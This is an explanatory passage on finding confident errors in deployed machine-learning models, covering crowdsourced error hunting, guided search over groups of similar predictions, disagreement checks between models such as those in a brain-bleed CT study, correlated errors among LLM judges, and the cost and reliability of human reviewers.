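Random checks are inefficient when serious errors are very rare. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost consider a classifier that detects hate speech, which appears on fewer than one web page in 1,000. If the classifier labels 5% of hateful pages as harmless, a reviewer has to read about 20,000 random pages to find one such error.

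They instead paid online workers to submit pages that the classifier would get wrong. Trusted reviewers checked each submission, and the payment rose with the classifier's confidence in its mistake, up to 50 cents. In an early version, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had labelled hateful, because those were easier to find. Some cheated by submitting random pages and claiming that the classifier was wrong. The researchers then set separate tasks for the two kinds of error, which let them reject irrelevant submissions automatically.

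The comparison was a random sample with equal numbers of pages from each range of scores.

| Classifier | Errors in sampled pages | Errors in submitted pages |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | More than 25% |

In a quarter of the errors workers found, the classifier was 100% confident that an offensive page was harmless. Most errors in the random sample were borderline cases. The errors workers found also had patterns in common, since a new model trained on some of them could classify others well. However, we cannot use the workers' submissions to estimate how common such errors are, because workers choose what to look for.

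*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* gives workers more guidance. It summarises the model's confident predictions as readable rules and challenges workers to find exceptions.

### Searching groups of similar predictions

A hospital can search its existing cases for confident errors, even though it cannot ask the public to submit new ones. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes a search method that needs only the model's predictions, its confidence and some features of each case. The method sorts confident predictions into groups with similar features and confidence, then uses the result of each check to choose which group to check next.

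After one check in every group, the method picks the group with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 × ln(total checks) / checks in this group)

The reward is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, minus a small cost. The second term favours groups with few checks. Suppose 100 checks have been made in total, including 40 in one group that found 20 errors and 10 in another that found 2. Ignoring costs, the groups' values are 0.98 and 1.16, so the next check goes to the second group, because its low error rate may be due to chance. The full method also gives old results less weight as a group runs out of unchecked cases.

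In one test, the researchers trained a classifier on photographs of black dogs and of cats that were not black, so it could separate them by colour alone. They then searched for errors among new photographs that it had labelled "cat" with more than 65% confidence, and could check up to 20% of them. The search concentrated on groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and checked fewer white cats, which the classifier usually got right.

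The other tests used film reviews, sentences labelled as objective or subjective, and book reviews given to a model trained on electronics reviews. The method did better than checking cases at random, checking those where the model was least confident, and checking those least like the training data. A more general search rule was slightly better at choosing among the groups in the book reviews.

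The method depends on errors being concentrated in groups that the available features can identify. In most of the tests, the researchers deliberately created such patterns by removing whole categories from the training data. If confident errors are scattered among ordinary cases, a guided search has no advantage over random checks.

### Disagreement with a second model

A second model can check every accepted case with little compute and send a person the cases where the two models' predictions differ. If the second model were also 98% accurate and its errors were independent of the first's, it would be wrong on only about one of the X-ray service's 60 daily confident errors. If both models had learned to rely on the same hospital marker, they could give the same wrong answer on many more.

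Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* on a commercial product that detects bleeding in the brain and gives only a yes or no answer. They trained five other networks to do the same task and compared the answers on 2,919 CT scans.

| | All five agree with the product | At least one disagrees |
|---|---|---|
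| **Product right** | 1,479 | 848 |
| **Product wrong** | 138 | 454 |

Reviewing every scan with any disagreement would catch 77% of the errors but require a person to read 45% of the scans. Among the scans with full agreement, 8.5% of the answers would still be wrong, including 21 scans on which all six systems missed a bleed. Many of the shared errors involved very small bleeds or features that looked like bleeding. Fang and colleagues warn that full agreement on a wrong answer could give doctors false confidence. They could not tell whether the product had been trained on the same public scans as their networks.

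A stricter rule flags a "no bleed" result only if all five networks disagree with it. The researchers estimated that when 5% of patients had a bleed, reviewing these flags would improve accuracy by only 0.41%, while doctors would review 1.4% of cases unnecessarily, so most of the flags would be false alarms.

Language models share many errors, too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Agreement was higher between models from the same company. It was also higher between more accurate models, even those from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic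 and Google, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause.

If people review only the cases on which models disagree, errors that the models share will be accepted. In *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges*, Huang, Pei and Wang (2026) used two language models to match 2,000 payment records to a list of merchants. The procedure accepted 1,633 answers on which the models agreed and sent the other 367 records to review. Of the accepted answers, five were wrong matches and 46 were "no match" when the list did contain a match. Removing the confidence threshold would not have corrected any of the 46, and two additional models were wrong on 24 of them.

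Huang and colleagues recommend sampling accepted answers, particularly the "no match" ones. The error rate was 6.6% for accepted "no match" answers and 0.5% for accepted matches. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, a reviewer would therefore need to check 44 "no match" answers, but 561 matches.

### Cost, delay and wrong reviews

Checking accepted cases takes time that reviewers could spend on more doubtful ones. At the X-ray service, about one in ten reviews just below the threshold catches an error. If the 64 daily checks replaced 64 of these reviews, the service would miss about six more errors a day but would find one confident error every two or three days. The checks are worthwhile mainly because they can reveal a larger problem, such as the 240 extra daily errors caused by the new scanner.

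To save money, Kore and colleagues suggest paying for labels only when a drift monitor raises an alarm. This would miss any harmful change that the monitor doesn't detect, so a few regular checks would still be useful.

Reviewers can also make mistakes, particularly if they see the model's answer and follow it. If they overlook 30% of the model's errors, the estimated error rate will be 30% too low on average. A hospital can hide the model's answer and mix the checks with ordinary reviews, so radiologists don't know which X-rays the model was confident about. It can also add old X-rays with known diagnoses to measure how many errors the radiologists miss.

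Some predictions cannot be verified immediately, however many cases people check. A radiologist can read an X-ray the same day, but a prediction that a patient will survive for six months takes six months to verify, and a cancer that was invisible at screening may take years to appear. Attenberg and colleagues point out that other errors may never be discovered. A customer will usually report a fraudulent card payment, but a hateful page that a classifier labelled harmless may go unreported. A person can still check such a page, but confirming heart disease may require an invasive test that doctors cannot justify for a random sample of patients. Later heart attacks and deaths provide only indirect evidence, as in the ECG study.

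### Recent practice and policy

*Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026) describes a deployed tool that ranks job applicants' CVs and suggests which ones a person should label. It used to suggest the CVs it was least certain about. In 2026, after an audit, its developers made it rotate through four score ranges, choosing each of the middle two twice as often as the highest or the lowest. A third of its suggestions now come from the highest and lowest ranges.

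In their May 2026 brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues urged policymakers to consider requiring companies to monitor their AI products after hospitals start using them. They promote comparing a product's answers with those of other networks. A rule that accepted this comparison as sufficient would leave unchecked any errors that all the networks share, including the 21 missed bleeds in the Stanford test.
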